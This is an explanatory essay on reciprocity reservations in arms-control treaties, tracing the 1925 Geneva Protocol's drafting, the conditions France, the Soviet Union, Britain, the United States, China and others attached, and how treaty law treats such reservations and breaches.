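# Reciprocity reservations in arms control: treaty obligations that depend on what rival states do

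## The 1925 gas ban and the problem of states outside it

A reciprocity reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty that it will follow one of the treaty's rules only toward states that have also accepted the rule, or only as long as its enemies obey it. The best-known examples are reservations to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a one-page treaty that bans the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. States made these reservations because of an old problem in arms control, which is that a state takes a risk if it gives up a weapon and a powerful rival keeps it, and it cannot make the rival sign. International limits on artificial intelligence face the same problem, and the absence of the United States or China would matter most.

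### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A delegate's signature on a treaty records that the government accepts the text and may go on to join, but it usually does not commit the state to carry the treaty out. The binding step is ratification, in which the government formally confirms its consent, often after a vote in its legislature. A state that has ratified a treaty in force is a party to it. A state that never signed can usually join later in one step, called accession or, in older treaties, adherence. States send their ratification and accession documents to a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the original text and tells the other states who has joined.

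The United States took more than two years to join Hague Convention IV of 1907, a code of rules for war on land. *Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), the convention's published text, lists the dates at its head. American delegates signed on 18 October 1907. The Senate gave its consent in March 1908, the president ratified in February 1909, and the government deposited its ratification with the Netherlands that November. The convention took effect sixty days later, on 26 January 1910. The United States took far longer to join the Geneva Protocol, which it signed in 1925 and ratified in 1975.

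A reservation is a statement, made on joining a treaty, that excludes or changes the legal effect of part of it for the state making the statement. Germany and Japan signed the 1907 convention with a reservation to Article 44 of its annexed regulations, which forbade an army to force people in occupied territory to give information about the other side's forces. Turkey made a reservation to Article 3, under which a state that broke the rules could owe compensation. Each government excluded a provision it disliked, regardless of what other states did. A reciprocity reservation keeps the rule but makes the state's obligation to follow it depend on what other states do.

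### Four places for a condition about rivals

A government that will accept a limit only if its rivals do can seek protection in the treaty's rule on entry into force, a reservation, a clause in the treaty's text, or the right to withdraw. The choice matters because the four work at different times and bind different states.

An entry-into-force rule can keep a treaty from taking effect until certain states have ratified it, so no state is bound before those states are. But any of them can then block the treaty by not ratifying, and the rule doesn't protect against a rival that joins and later cheats.

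A state writes a reservation to address its own concerns and attaches it when joining a treaty, so the treaty can bind some parties conditionally and others unconditionally. A clause in the treaty's text is one that the negotiators agreed on together, and it applies to every party for as long as the treaty is in force.

Withdrawal is the bluntest of the four. Article 8 of the 1907 convention let a state leave by giving notice, without showing that anyone had done wrong, but the notice took effect only after a year. A government whose enemy had just broken the rules would have had to keep obeying them for that year, and would then have dropped its obligations toward everyone, including parties that had complied. The Geneva Protocol has no withdrawal article.

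Governments can also impose the condition without writing it down, by withholding their own ratifications. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders 2025), a working paper on the treaty's origins, this is largely what happened to a 1919 convention on the arms trade. Most states that had negotiated the convention found its terms acceptable, but many waited for the United States and other big arms producers to ratify. In July 1922 the United States told them that it could not ratify.

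### The general participation clause

Article 2 of the 1907 convention contained a general participation clause, the most drastic kind of condition in a treaty's text. It confined the rules to relations between parties, and even then they applied "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention".

If states A and B, both parties, fight on opposite sides of a war, the rules apply between them. Then C, which never ratified, joins the war as B's ally. Under the first half of the article alone, A would still have to follow the rules against B's soldiers, but not against C's. The second half also releases A and B from following them against each other. There is some logic to this, since A would otherwise face a coalition in which B's army followed the rules and C's did not. But the release applies regardless of C's size or how many soldiers it sends.

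The First World War provides an example under a different treaty. Montenegro, a very small kingdom, was not a party to the Geneva Convention of the time, and Toman notes in a legal commentary that, under the strict terms of the law, this ruled out applying the convention anywhere in the conflict. Armies may well keep following a rule that no longer legally binds them. Still, a clause of this kind is most likely to fail in a large coalition war, where the chance of a missing ratification is highest and the rules protect the most people.

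### The Washington treaty of 1922

States had adopted a declaration against asphyxiating gases at The Hague in 1899, but it did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. According to The Trench, a website that publishes Zanders's research, the first chlorine attack took place in April 1915, and gas was used daily at the front from then until the armistice. The victors then forbade Germany to make or possess gas but continued their own programmes.

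In the winter of 1921–22 the United States invited the other main naval powers to a conference in Washington. A subcommittee of experts there would have banned the use of gas against cities but let armies use it on each other. Their opening argument, which Zanders reproduces, was that no nation would dare to join an agreement "which an unscrupulous enemy might break" on finding its opponents unprepared. The American delegation overrode them, relying on an advisory committee that the president had picked to represent the public. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted a complete ban on use. He granted that governments would break such rules under the stress of war, but counted on world opinion to punish them.

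The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a gas ban on 6 February 1922 as Article V of a treaty that dealt mostly with submarines. Under Article VI of the official text, *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922), the treaty would take effect "on the deposit of all the ratifications", so each of the five had a veto. France objected to the submarine provisions and never ratified, so the treaty never took effect, even though the other four had ratified it.

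The dispute over submarines kept the gas ban from taking effect among the five signatories and also prevented other countries from joining. Article VII provided for the United States to invite every other country, and members of the League of Nations, the international organisation set up after the war, were keen to join. But the United States could not send the invitations because the treaty was not in force.

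A more modest arms convention, which borrowed from the Washington text, did better. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua signed it in February 1923, and it was in force by November 1924. In its gas article they promised not to use such weapons in war, without the Washington treaty's limiting words "as between themselves". That promise was easier to make in Central America, because none of the five bordered a country with a large chemical industry.

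### From a ban on exports to a ban on use

The Geneva Protocol came out of a conference of forty-four delegations that met in Geneva on 4 May 1925 to draft a treaty on the arms trade. Three days later Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed that the parties stop exporting gas meant for war. Poland asked for germ weapons to be covered too.

Burton had pointed out two weaknesses in the proposal before reading it aloud. One was the difficulty of separating war gases from industrial chemicals. According to expert evidence that reached the conference, most of the substances were ordinary industrial materials, and a chemist from Columbia University thought that factories could switch to making weapons almost overnight. The other weakness was inequality, because countries with a chemical industry could go on making gas while countries without one could no longer buy it.

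The inequality worried delegates more than it might today. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) explains that European governments in the 1920s feared a rival's near-monopoly on gas more than its spread to many countries, and that several of them thought selling chemical factories to weaker states was good for their own security. Several weeks before the Protocol existed, Turkey's delegate, Colonel Mehmed Tevfik Bey, argued that if one side in a war used gas and its use was definitely established, the opponent should have the right to use it freely, which meant that a ban would lapse against an enemy who broke it.

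By late May the conference's military committee had more or less given up on the export ban. Britain's Colonel Lowe said that stopping exports of gas "would not prevent its use". General de Marinis of Italy argued that trade controls made sense only if all states first pledged not to wage chemical war. That moved the discussion to the use of gas and to who would be bound.

Russia was the obvious outsider, and the Soviet government had declined its invitation to the conference. The peace treaty bound Germany, and the other great powers had at least signed the Washington treaty, but Russia was party to neither. The Nordic and eastern European members of the League were already preoccupied with Russia's position outside it. De Marinis expected that Moscow "would certainly make reserves concerning the use of toxic gases", and doubted that the conference could conclude a convention without Russia.

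Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil summed up the committee's discussion in two conclusions, which Zanders (2025) paraphrases in a shorter book chapter, also called *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The first was that export restrictions would put countries that made no gas at an enormous disadvantage. The second was that a powerful nation that stayed outside the convention would leave even the gas-producing countries that obeyed it in "a position of dangerous inequality". The admiral had begun the conference as a spokesman for weak states, but his point about outsiders also applied to strong ones, which may be why it persuaded the committee.

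De Marinis wrote both conclusions into a resolution calling for a later special conference that Russia might agree to attend. The committee adopted it unanimously. If the matter had ended there, the gas ban would have had to wait for Russia, much as the Washington treaty had waited for France.

Switzerland objected to the delay, and the United States wanted to keep the initiative. As late as 3 June, a telegram in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Burton)* suggested only a resolution expressing the "hope" that states would try to prohibit gas exports. Two days later, Burton proposed that the more than forty states at the conference turn Article V of the Washington treaty into a separate document and leave it open for others to sign. If they would not, President Coolidge was ready to call his own conference. The delegates agreed to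 Burton's proposal. Poland got germ weapons put back into the draft on 8 June, and the signing followed on 17 June.

Nobody had solved the problem of Russia. The delegates had found a form of treaty that could start without it.

### What the Protocol binds and what it leaves free

The last operative paragraph of the *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925) takes this form. The treaty comes into force for each signatory on the day it deposits its ratification, and from then on binds it toward the states that have already done the same. Because no set list of countries has to ratify first, no single government could block the treaty the way France had blocked its predecessor. Hansard (1925) records that in July 1925 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that twenty-five states had signed and that the Protocol would apply between those that ratified.

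The parties accept the ban on gas, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and agree to be bound "as between themselves". That last phrase, taken from the Washington text, limits the ban to an obligation that the parties owe one another, so a state outside the treaty has no claim on the parties.

This condition depends on what rivals do, but it is much milder than the general participation clause. In the earlier example of a war between A, B and C, if C enters without having joined the Protocol, the treaty leaves A free to use gas against C. A and B still may not use it against each other.

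Zanders finds a second limit in the same paragraph. On this reading, the Protocol is a contract, so if one party uses gas, another party in the war may respond with gas. The text supports this limit less clearly, because "as between themselves" specifies to whom a government owes the promise but not what happens once somebody breaks it. Many governments spelled out both limits in reservations when they joined. Zanders takes these reservations as emphasis, but they also suggest that the governments did not want to leave the point to interpretation.

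The freedom to use gas on outsiders applied to great powers that had not joined and, according to Zanders, to insurgent groups and to colonies, which other states did not recognise as sovereign. Spain, for example, used chemical weapons against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927, before, during and after the Geneva conference.

The Protocol also left parties free to develop, manufacture and store gas and germ weapons, and it set up no inspectors and no body to judge accusations. Later treaties banned possession of germ weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Until then, a government could ratify the Protocol and still keep a full arsenal ready for use against a state that had not joined, or against one that had joined and violated it.

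## The two conditions states attached to the gas ban

France was the first state to ratify the Geneva Protocol, in May 1926, and attached a short, two-paragraph reservation. Belgium, Bulgaria, Chile and Estonia later copied it almost word for word, while Britain and the Soviet Union wrote close variants. *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn, 1969) collected the reservations that states had filed by then. George Bunn, a former general counsel of the US government's arms control agency, wanted the Senate to approve the Protocol, so he had to work out how the reservations affected it.

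### Bound only toward other members

The first paragraph of the French reservation makes the Protocol binding on France only toward states that have signed or ratified it or that may later accede. This is a membership condition, a term that makes an obligation apply only toward states that have joined, or only after certain other states have joined. It adds very little, because the Protocol's parties had already agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Bunn attributed it to an abundance of caution and doubted that it was a true reservation, since it did not change the treaty's legal effect.

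Read literally, the paragraph commits France to slightly more than the Protocol requires. The Protocol binds a party toward states that have deposited their ratifications, but the French wording also covers states that have only signed. Japan and the United States had signed but did not ratify until 1970 and 1975 respectively, so the literal wording bound France toward two great powers that were not bound in return. Bunn thought France meant this only as a gesture to signatories that it expected to ratify soon. Britain avoided the problem in 1930 by limiting its obligation to states that had "both signed and ratified" the Protocol or had acceded to it.

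The membership condition later lost most of its remaining force because of customary law, which arises from general practice accepted as law and binds states whether or not they joined a treaty. If custom forbids everyone to start using gas, a state owes that restraint to outsiders as well as to members. For decades several legal scholars doubted that such a custom existed, in large part because the United States, the strongest military power, had not joined the Protocol. Bunn believed that a 1966 United Nations vote had settled the matter. Ninety-one states, including the United States and Japan, supported a resolution calling on all states to observe the Protocol's principles, and none opposed it. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also treats the membership condition as obsolete.

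### Released when an enemy breaks the ban

The rest of the French reservation is a conduct condition, which ends or loosens an obligation when another state breaks the rule. The Protocol would "ipso facto cease to be binding" on France toward "any enemy State whose armed forces or whose allies fail to respect" its prohibitions. *Ipso facto* means "by that very fact", so the release is automatic.

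Zanders's view that such statements only add emphasis seems right for the simplest case. If German troops had gassed French troops, ordinary treaty law would have let France stop honouring the Protocol toward Germany. But the French wording covers much more than that case, and it also omits a good deal.

The use of gas or germ weapons in war triggers the release. Making or storing them is not enough. Staying outside the treaty is not enough either, which is the main difference from the general participation clause in the Hague conventions. The user doesn't have to be a party to the Protocol. SIPRI found this incoherent, because the membership condition treats the ban as a contract among members, while the conduct condition attaches consequences when an outsider breaks a promise it never made. The victim doesn't have to be France and, on SIPRI's reading of the text, doesn't even have to be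 France's ally.

The wording sets no threshold for a violation, so a single shell fired by one reckless battery would seem to count as much as a campaign ordered from the capital. Nor did the parties agree on which substances the Protocol covered. By the 1960s the United States maintained that it did not cover tear gas, while the Soviet Union and its allies maintained that it did. An army could therefore release its enemy from the ban by using a weapon its own government believed lawful.

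The French text also does not specify who decides whether a breach has happened. The Protocol created no inspectors or court, so the decision fell to the government that wanted to be released. Democratic Kampuchea, the name under which a Cambodian coalition government joined in 1983, made this explicit. In its reservation, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1987), it "reserves the right to consider" that the Protocol has ceased to bind it toward such an enemy.

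In the League of Nations' disarmament talks between the wars, according to SIPRI, many states opposed answering gas with gas under any circumstances. Those that wanted to keep the option spoke of collective measures, taken only after an impartial investigation had established that an aggressor had used chemical weapons. The French-style reservations do not require an investigation before a state retaliates.

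The gap matters because accusations can be hard to check. During the Korean War, North Korea and China accused American forces of germ warfare. The United States denied it, and the accusers refused to let a United Nations commission investigate in their territory. A government with a French-style reservation could treat such an accusation as proven and act on it, and the other side would have no agreed way to contest the finding.

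Once released, France would still owe its obligations to every party that was not an enemy, and to any enemy whose own forces and allies had kept to the ban. The release is therefore narrower than under a general participation clause, which frees all the belligerents. But SIPRI reads "whose allies" as one or several of the allies, so a gas attack by one member of a coalition would free France from its obligations to all the members it is at war with.

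The French reservation sets no limit on what France may then do. The whole Protocol ceases to bind France toward that enemy, so on a literal reading France could answer a small gas attack with a large one, or with germ weapons. *Geneva Protocol*, a page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes such reservations as keeping a right to "retaliate in kind", but the French text contains neither "in kind" nor any equivalent.

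This distinguishes the release from a reprisal, which is an otherwise unlawful act of war that a state may commit, within limits, to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts. The legal scholar William O'Brien, whose rules Bunn cites, would allow a reprisal only after the enemy had committed a violation and the victim had tried all lawful means to make it stop, with no reasonable hope that they would work. The reprisal would also have to be proportionate. A reprisal still breaks a rule that binds the state, though with an excuse, while a reservation releases the state from the rule itself.

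Lawyers have tried to narrow that difference. Bunn thought that the preliminary steps for a reprisal would apply even after a reservation had suspended the Protocol. SIPRI argued that a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's purpose, and that this one therefore probably permits only countermeasures in reasonable proportion to the offence, aimed mainly at making the enemy stop. These readings are sensible and customary law supports them, but they come from outside the text. Read alone, the French paragraph promises not to use gas first and sets no limits on the response if an enemy does.

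SIPRI takes the release to last for the rest of the hostilities, but the French wording doesn't settle whether the obligation can return. An enemy that used gas in March and stopped in April may no longer be one whose forces "fail to respect" the ban, in which case the obligation could revive during the war. The wording could equally mean that one failure is enough to end the obligation for the rest of the hostilities. By contrast, a rule suspended for a reprisal applies in full again as soon as the reprisal ends. The uncertainty weakens the reservation as a tool for restoring compliance, because an enemy that has used gas once has less reason to stop if stopping does not restore its protection.

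### Japan, China, France and Germany

Bunn concluded that under the French wording, France would have been free to use gas against Germany if Japan had used gas against China before France fell in 1940.

France, Germany and China had all joined the Protocol by the end of 1929, but Japan had only signed it and was not a party. Japan would therefore not have broken the treaty by using gas on Chinese troops, though its armed forces would have failed to respect the prohibitions. Germany was France's enemy, and Bunn treats Japan as Germany's ally. Because an enemy's ally had used gas, the Protocol would no longer bind France toward Germany, even if Germany had kept its own promise and the attack had taken place thousands of kilometres from any French soldier.

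France would not have had this freedom without the conduct condition. Ordinary treaty law lets a party harmed by a serious violation suspend its obligations toward the violator, but Germany had committed no violation, so France could not have relied on that rule. For that reason, Bunn called the paragraph a true reservation, at least as it applied to allies.

The example also shows how much the condition depends on the meaning of "allies". Germany, Italy and Japan did not sign their military pact until September 1940, three months after France had surrendered. In the period Bunn chose, Germany and Japan were formally partners against the Soviet Union but were not fighting a common war. A French government that wanted to use gas could have called them allies, which Germany could have disputed. The French paragraph does not define the term, and SIPRI found the concept legally vague and dependent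 on politics.

### How other governments changed the wording

The Soviet Union's 1928 reservation addressed informal alliances. It follows the French one but refers to allies "de jure or in fact", a phrase Romania and Canada also used. The English is ambiguous because "in fact" could describe either the allies or their failure to respect the ban. Bunn consulted a translation by specialists in Soviet treaty practice, which reads "formal or factual allies" of the enemy, and concluded that the Soviet version was no broader than the French. Still, Germany could not have escaped the Soviet wording by pointing out that it had no signed pact with Japan.

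Britain's 1930 reservation is slightly narrower, releasing it from the ban only if the armed forces of an enemy or of the enemy's allies break it. A violation by an ally's police or secret service might release a state under the French wording but would not under the British. Britain had also declared on signing that its signature did not bind India or any dominion (a self-governing country of the Empire) that was a separate member of the League. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa filed reservations with the same content as Britain's, and India repeated the British text. Canada combined the British opening with the Soviet phrase about allies, while Ireland drafted its own wording to much the same effect.

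The Netherlands made a more substantial change in its 1930 reservation, which contains only the conduct condition and applies only to "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar materials. If an enemy or its ally used gas, the Dutch could use gas, but the ban on germ weapons still bound them.

Spain accepted the Protocol in 1929 toward any state that accepted and carried out the same obligation, "that is to say, on condition of reciprocity". Siam, now Thailand, used the same formula. Under it, a state's obligation toward another depends only on whether that other state has accepted the ban and is observing it. Germany met both conditions, so Spain would have stayed bound toward Germany whatever Japan did.

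A few later reservations narrowed or widened the conditions for release from the ban. Mongolia's, from 1968, applies when a state violates the ban against Mongolia or its allies, and releases Mongolia only toward "that State". Israel's, from 1969, also counts violations by irregular forces and by groups or individuals operating from the enemy's territory. An attack by one person could therefore release Israel toward a government that had no part in it. Kuwait's, from 1971, applies only to a breach by another party and does not mention allies.

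The table compares the main versions. The last column gives the literal result of each one in Bunn's example, assuming that the state in question is at war with Germany.

| State and year | Separate membership condition | Whose breach releases the state | Weapons covered by the release | Free to use gas on Germany after Japan gasses China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1926 | Yes | An enemy's forces or its allies | Gas and germ | Yes |
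| Soviet Union, 1928 | Yes | An enemy's forces or its allies "de jure or in fact" | Gas and germ | Yes |
| Spain, 1929 | Part of one reciprocity phrase | The other state itself | Gas and germ | No |
| Britain, 1930 | Yes | An enemy's forces or its allies' forces | Gas and germ | Yes |
| Netherlands, 1930 | No | An enemy's forces or its allies | Gas only | Yes |
| China, 1952 | Unclear | Unclear | Gas and germ | Unclear |
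| Mongolia, 1968 | No | A state that attacks Mongolia or its allies | Gas and germ | No |
| United States, 1975 | No | An enemy state or any of its allies | Gas only | Yes |

Bunn considered the differences minor, and they were minor for his purpose of persuading senators that the existing reservations were no obstacle. They matter more to anyone drafting a new conditional promise, since a few words about allies decide whether Japan's use of gas would free a state to use gas against Japan's ally Germany.

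### The American and Chinese statements

The US reservation grew out of a change in weapons policy. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether and the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. He also announced that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate, which had never approved it. Because the Protocol treated chemical and biological weapons alike and the new policy did not, the administration had to reconcile the two. Kissinger (1970), a government memo from February 1970, listed three ways to do this, beginning with a reservation limited to gas.

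The administration chose that course in the reservation it sent to the Senate in August 1970, which SIPRI reprints. Under this text, the Protocol would no longer restrict American use of gas and similar materials against an enemy state once that state "or any of its allies" had broken the ban. The text contains no membership condition, so the United States did not expressly reserve a freedom to use gas against states outside the Protocol. It keeps the extension to allies in full, and because it does not mention armed forces, a breach by any arm of the enemy government would count.

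The Senate's foreign relations committee held up the Protocol for four years, mostly because it would not accept the administration's view that the treaty did not cover tear gas and herbicides. According to a treaty history that NTI hosts, the two sides reached a compromise in 1974. The administration renounced most first use of these substances in war as a matter of national policy, and the committee agreed not to dispute its interpretation. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously that December, and President Ford ratified it on 22 January 1975. The American reservation, as given in the same history's list of parties, matches the 1970 proposal. It releases the United States only from the ban on chemical weapons, and only toward an enemy whose forces or allies break the Protocol's prohibitions.

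Sources disagree about what the Dutch and American reservations achieve by covering only gas. According to the treaty history, they mean that neither country may use biological weapons against another party in any situation. SIPRI disagreed about the American one. If the law gives every state a right to answer a germ attack with germs, which SIPRI doubted, then a state keeps that right unless it expressly gives it up. On this view the American text adds nothing to the ban on germ weapons, and its main literal effect is to free the United States to use gas for purposes other than retaliation once an enemy has used it. SIPRI's logic seems right, although the reservation sent a clear enough political signal against germ weapons, and Nixon's separate renunciation gave up any such right, which the reservation could not do.

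China's statement is harder to establish precisely. The previous Chinese government had joined the Protocol in August 1929 without a reservation. On 13 July 1952, during the Korean War, the People's Republic declared that it recognised that accession as binding. The United Nations' *Cablegram dated 16 July 1952 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1952) records China's message on the subject. In SIPRI's rendering, China considers itself bound on condition that "all the other contracting and acceding Powers" reciprocate.

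If "all" means what it appears to mean, one party's use of gas anywhere could release China toward every other party, including those that had kept the ban and were at peace with China. If China meant only that it would treat each state as that state treated others, the condition is close to Spain's. In the treaty history's list of parties, China instead holds both of the French conditions, a release toward enemies and an extension to their allies. A government trying to predict China's conduct in a war would need to know which version is correct. This still matters because NTI lists both China and the United States among the states that hold reservations, although many others have withdrawn theirs.

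### Whether the words about allies restrain a coalition

Henri Meyrowitz, a French authority on the law of war, gave the best argument for including allies. Bunn quotes it from an April 1967 paper commissioned by SIPRI, which built its own analysis on it. Meyrowitz noted that members of a coalition are not equally exposed. A country far from the front may be able to use gas with little fear of a reply, while its partner has crowded cities within range of enemy bombers. The exposed partner has no special reason to object if the enemy may retaliate only against the user. But if the enemy may retaliate against the whole coalition, that partner could lose its protection because of its ally's decision, so it will press the ally not to use gas. Meyrowitz considered this deterrent effect "far from negligible".

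The French wording about allies can put some pressure even on a government that never joined the Protocol, through its partners that did. The Protocol did not bind Japan, but the French wording would have given Germany a reason to want Japan to behave as if it did. Major William Neinast, an American officer writing in the 1960s, noticed the same effect on the United States, which had not joined either. He warned that any American use of biological weapons would have to take account of its effect on the treaty obligations of allies that were parties.

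Bunn added that the wording suited the alliances of the Cold War. NATO's members had agreed to treat an attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and the Soviet Union had made similar promises to its partners. If East Germany attacked West Germany with gas, he wrote, the NATO allies might expect the United States to retaliate against the Soviet Union unless Moscow acted immediately to prevent another attack. He compared this with President Kennedy's warning during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that the United States would treat a missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack.

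The objection is that the same wording lets a local breach spread to the whole war. Before anyone uses gas, each member of a coalition has a reason to restrain the others. Once one member uses it, that reason is gone, and the enemy is free to use gas against all of them, including any that argued against using it. SIPRI considered the benefit for initial restraint and the danger of later escalation equally obvious.

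Disagreement about tear gas makes the danger worse. SIPRI describes a state that uses tear gas, believing it to be lawful. Its opponent believes tear gas is banned, so it thinks it may reply with something more harmful, and does. The first state sees this reply as the first use of a prohibited weapon, which it may answer in turn. The two could escalate from an irritant to the deadliest agents without either breaking the law as it understood it. The wording about allies brings more countries into such an exchange, each with its own view of who started it.

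Meyrowitz's mechanism also works only if the exposed ally learns of the plan in time and has some means of stopping it. Moscow could probably have stopped an East German gas attack. It is much less likely that Berlin could have controlled Japanese commanders in China, and in that case the French wording would have made Germany answer for a decision it could not prevent. Another difficulty is that legal responsibility for a violation normally rests with the state that commits it. SIPRI thought that an ally would at least have to support the violation actively before an enemy could hold it responsible too.

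The French paragraph extends the ban's consequences to allies in two ways. It lets France respond when the victim is another country, which SIPRI called the active solidarity of allies, and it lets France respond against a country other than the attacker, which SIPRI called passive solidarity. Active solidarity is easier to defend because the United Nations Charter already allows states to help a victim of armed attack under the right of collective self-defence. Passive solidarity creates the pressure that Meyrowitz valued, but it also spreads the fighting to countries that had kept the rule.

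A government can treat a gas attack on its allies as an attack on itself without threatening the attacker's allies. When President Roosevelt warned the Axis powers against using gas in 1943, he promised to treat an attack on any of the Allies as an attack on the United States, but he threatened to retaliate only against the "perpetrator". Mongolia's reservation does much the same. A gas attack on Mongolia's allies releases it from the ban, but only toward the state that attacked them. An ally of the attacker stays protected as long as it obeys the ban itself, so it has less reason to prevent its partner from using gas.

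## What a reservation changes for everyone else

A reservation to a treaty with many parties applies between pairs of states. The French reservation to the Geneva Protocol changed the obligations between France and each of the other parties, but not the obligations those parties had to one another. To work out whether the Protocol lets one state use gas on another, a lawyer has to read both states' reservations and find out whether either state objected to the other's.

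The modern rules come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Under Article 4, the convention covers only treaties that states conclude after it took effect in January 1980, so it doesn't govern the 1925 Geneva Protocol directly. But Buergenthal (1970), in *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, called it a "highly authoritative guide" to interpreting all treaties, and lawyers have used it to analyse the gas ban.

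### Acceptance, silence and objection

Under the traditional approach, a reservation was invalid unless every party accepted it. The Secretary-General of the United Nations followed this approach as depositary of UN treaties, while the American states let a government join even if others objected to its reservation. The difference became a practical problem when some states objected to others' reservations to the Genocide Convention of 1948. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state could be a party if some parties rejected its reservation and others did not.

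In *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), the International Court of Justice concluded by seven votes to five that a state could be a party to the convention even if some parties objected to its reservation, provided the reservation was compatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". Each party judges compatibility for itself, so a party that finds the reservation incompatible may treat the reserving state as outside the treaty even though others accept it as a party. The Court admitted that such disagreements were a real disadvantage and noted that an article on reservations in the treaty could have prevented them.

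The Court confined its answer to the Genocide Convention, and part of its reasoning doesn't apply well to a ban on gas. It held that the parties to that convention had no separate interests, only a common interest in preventing genocide, so there was no need to maintain a "perfect contractual balance" between rights and duties. The governments that attached conditions to the Geneva Protocol cared a great deal about that balance, since none of them wanted to be attacked with gas without being free to use it in return.

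Whether their reservations pass the test depends on how one reads the Protocol's purpose. An unlimited release from the ban works against the Protocol if the purpose is to keep gas off the battlefield, but is part of the bargain if the purpose is mutual restraint among rivals. The preamble's stated aim is a ban that all nations accept as international law, which favours the first view. But the reservations probably made it easier for France, Britain and the Soviet Union to join, and a ban without them would have been much less useful.

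SIPRI saw no conflict between the Geneva Protocol's purpose and the part of the reservations that made allies share responsibility. But it thought that the latest reservations at the time, which Mongolia, Nigeria, Israel, Kuwait and Libya made between 1968 and 1971, contradicted that purpose where they cancelled a state's obligations after a breach. No party seems to have pursued this argument, and Bunn found no recorded objection to any of the reservations filed by 1969.

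States sometimes object to reservations on humanitarian treaties. The Lieber Institute's *Reservations in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Validity* (2025), by Geneva law professor Robert Kolb, reviews the statements that twenty-three states attached to the Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians. Kolb found only one type that clearly reduced the rights of the people the Conventions protect. Albania, Russia and several other states had refused to keep prisoner-of-war protections for people convicted of war crimes, and Australia, Barbados, Britain and the United States objected. Lawyers also still disagree about the Genocide Convention. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* (2025) discusses whether a state may opt out of Article IX, which lets parties bring disputes to the International Court of Justice.

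The Vienna Convention turned the Court's test into a general rule. Under Article 19, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it (as several later arms treaties do), the treaty permits only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 20, another party counts as accepting the reservation if it does not object within twelve months of learning of it, or by the time it joins the treaty, if that is later. But under the same article, if a treaty is among a few states and each consents only on the basis that the whole treaty applies between all of them, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. The five-power Washington treaty of 1922 might have been such a treaty.

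Objecting to a conduct condition achieves very little. The treaty still takes effect between the two states unless the objecting state definitely declares that it does not want this. If the treaty does take effect, then under Article 21 the provisions that the reservation concerns do not apply between them "to the extent of the reservation". Suppose a state objected to the French release but kept the Protocol in force with France. The ban would still cease to apply in the cases France had described, nearly the same result as if the state had accepted the reservation. To deny France the release, the objecting state would have to refuse to have the Protocol in force with France, which would leave it with no treaty promise from France.

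When another state accepts a reservation, Article 21 changes the treaty for that state "to the same extent". The accepting state therefore gains the same release, which the reserving state may not welcome. Germany joined the Protocol in 1929 without a reservation, knowing of the French one, so under this rule Germany also had that release toward France. If Britain, as France's ally in 1939, had used gas on German troops, the Protocol would have ceased to bind Germany toward France, even if France had never used gas. A state whose release mentions allies thus makes its own protection depend on how its allies behave.

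### Italy, the Soviet Union and Japan

Bunn applied the rule on silence to Italy, which joined the Protocol without a reservation on 3 April 1928. France had filed its reservation almost two years earlier, so Italy already knew those terms when it joined. The Soviet Union joined two days after Italy. Italy had received no notice of the Soviet reservation when it joined, so that reservation could affect Italy only if Italy's later silence counted as agreement.

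Bunn concluded that Italy's silence counted as acceptance of the Soviet release. Italy had not objected to a similar French release before joining, so it had little reason to object to the Soviet one. He also relied on the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Vienna Convention, whose 1966 draft already treated twelve months' silence as acceptance, though he acknowledged that some older authorities disagreed. On his view, Italy and the Soviet Union had the same rights against each other.

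The table shows the treaty obligations among four states in 1930 if Bunn was right about silence. Japan had signed the Protocol but was not a party.

| Pair of states | Does the Protocol forbid them to use gas on each other? | What releases them in a war between them |
|---|---|---|
| France and the Soviet Union | Yes | Use of gas or germ weapons by the other state or its allies; both reserved this |
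| France and Italy | Yes | The same; Italy shares the release that France reserved |
| Soviet Union and Italy | Yes | The same; Italy shares the Soviet release because it did not object |
| France and Japan | Not Japan; France only if one takes its reference to signatories literally | Use by Japan or its allies ends whatever France owes |
| Soviet Union and Japan | No | There is no treaty obligation to release |
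| Italy and Japan | No | There is no treaty obligation to release |

Italy and Poland both joined without reservations, so under Article 21 their allies' reservations did not change the treaty between them. If the Soviet Union had used gas in a war between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, Italy would still have been barred from using gas against Poland, as long as Poland itself kept to the ban.

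Bunn doubted that such distinctions would matter in practice. He expected that if one enemy used gas, each alliance would consider all its members free to use it against every member of the other side, as long as some of them had reserved that freedom. He may well be right about how governments would behave, but as a legal rule this would give Italy a freedom against Poland that neither country had reserved.

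### Suspending the treaty after a breach

If an enemy uses gas, a party without a reservation may still be able to suspend the treaty or carry out a reprisal. How much a conduct condition adds depends on how far these two rights already go.

Suspension requires a material breach, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines as an unauthorised repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A party specially affected by the breach may then suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and the violator. Only the other parties, by unanimous agreement, can terminate the treaty.

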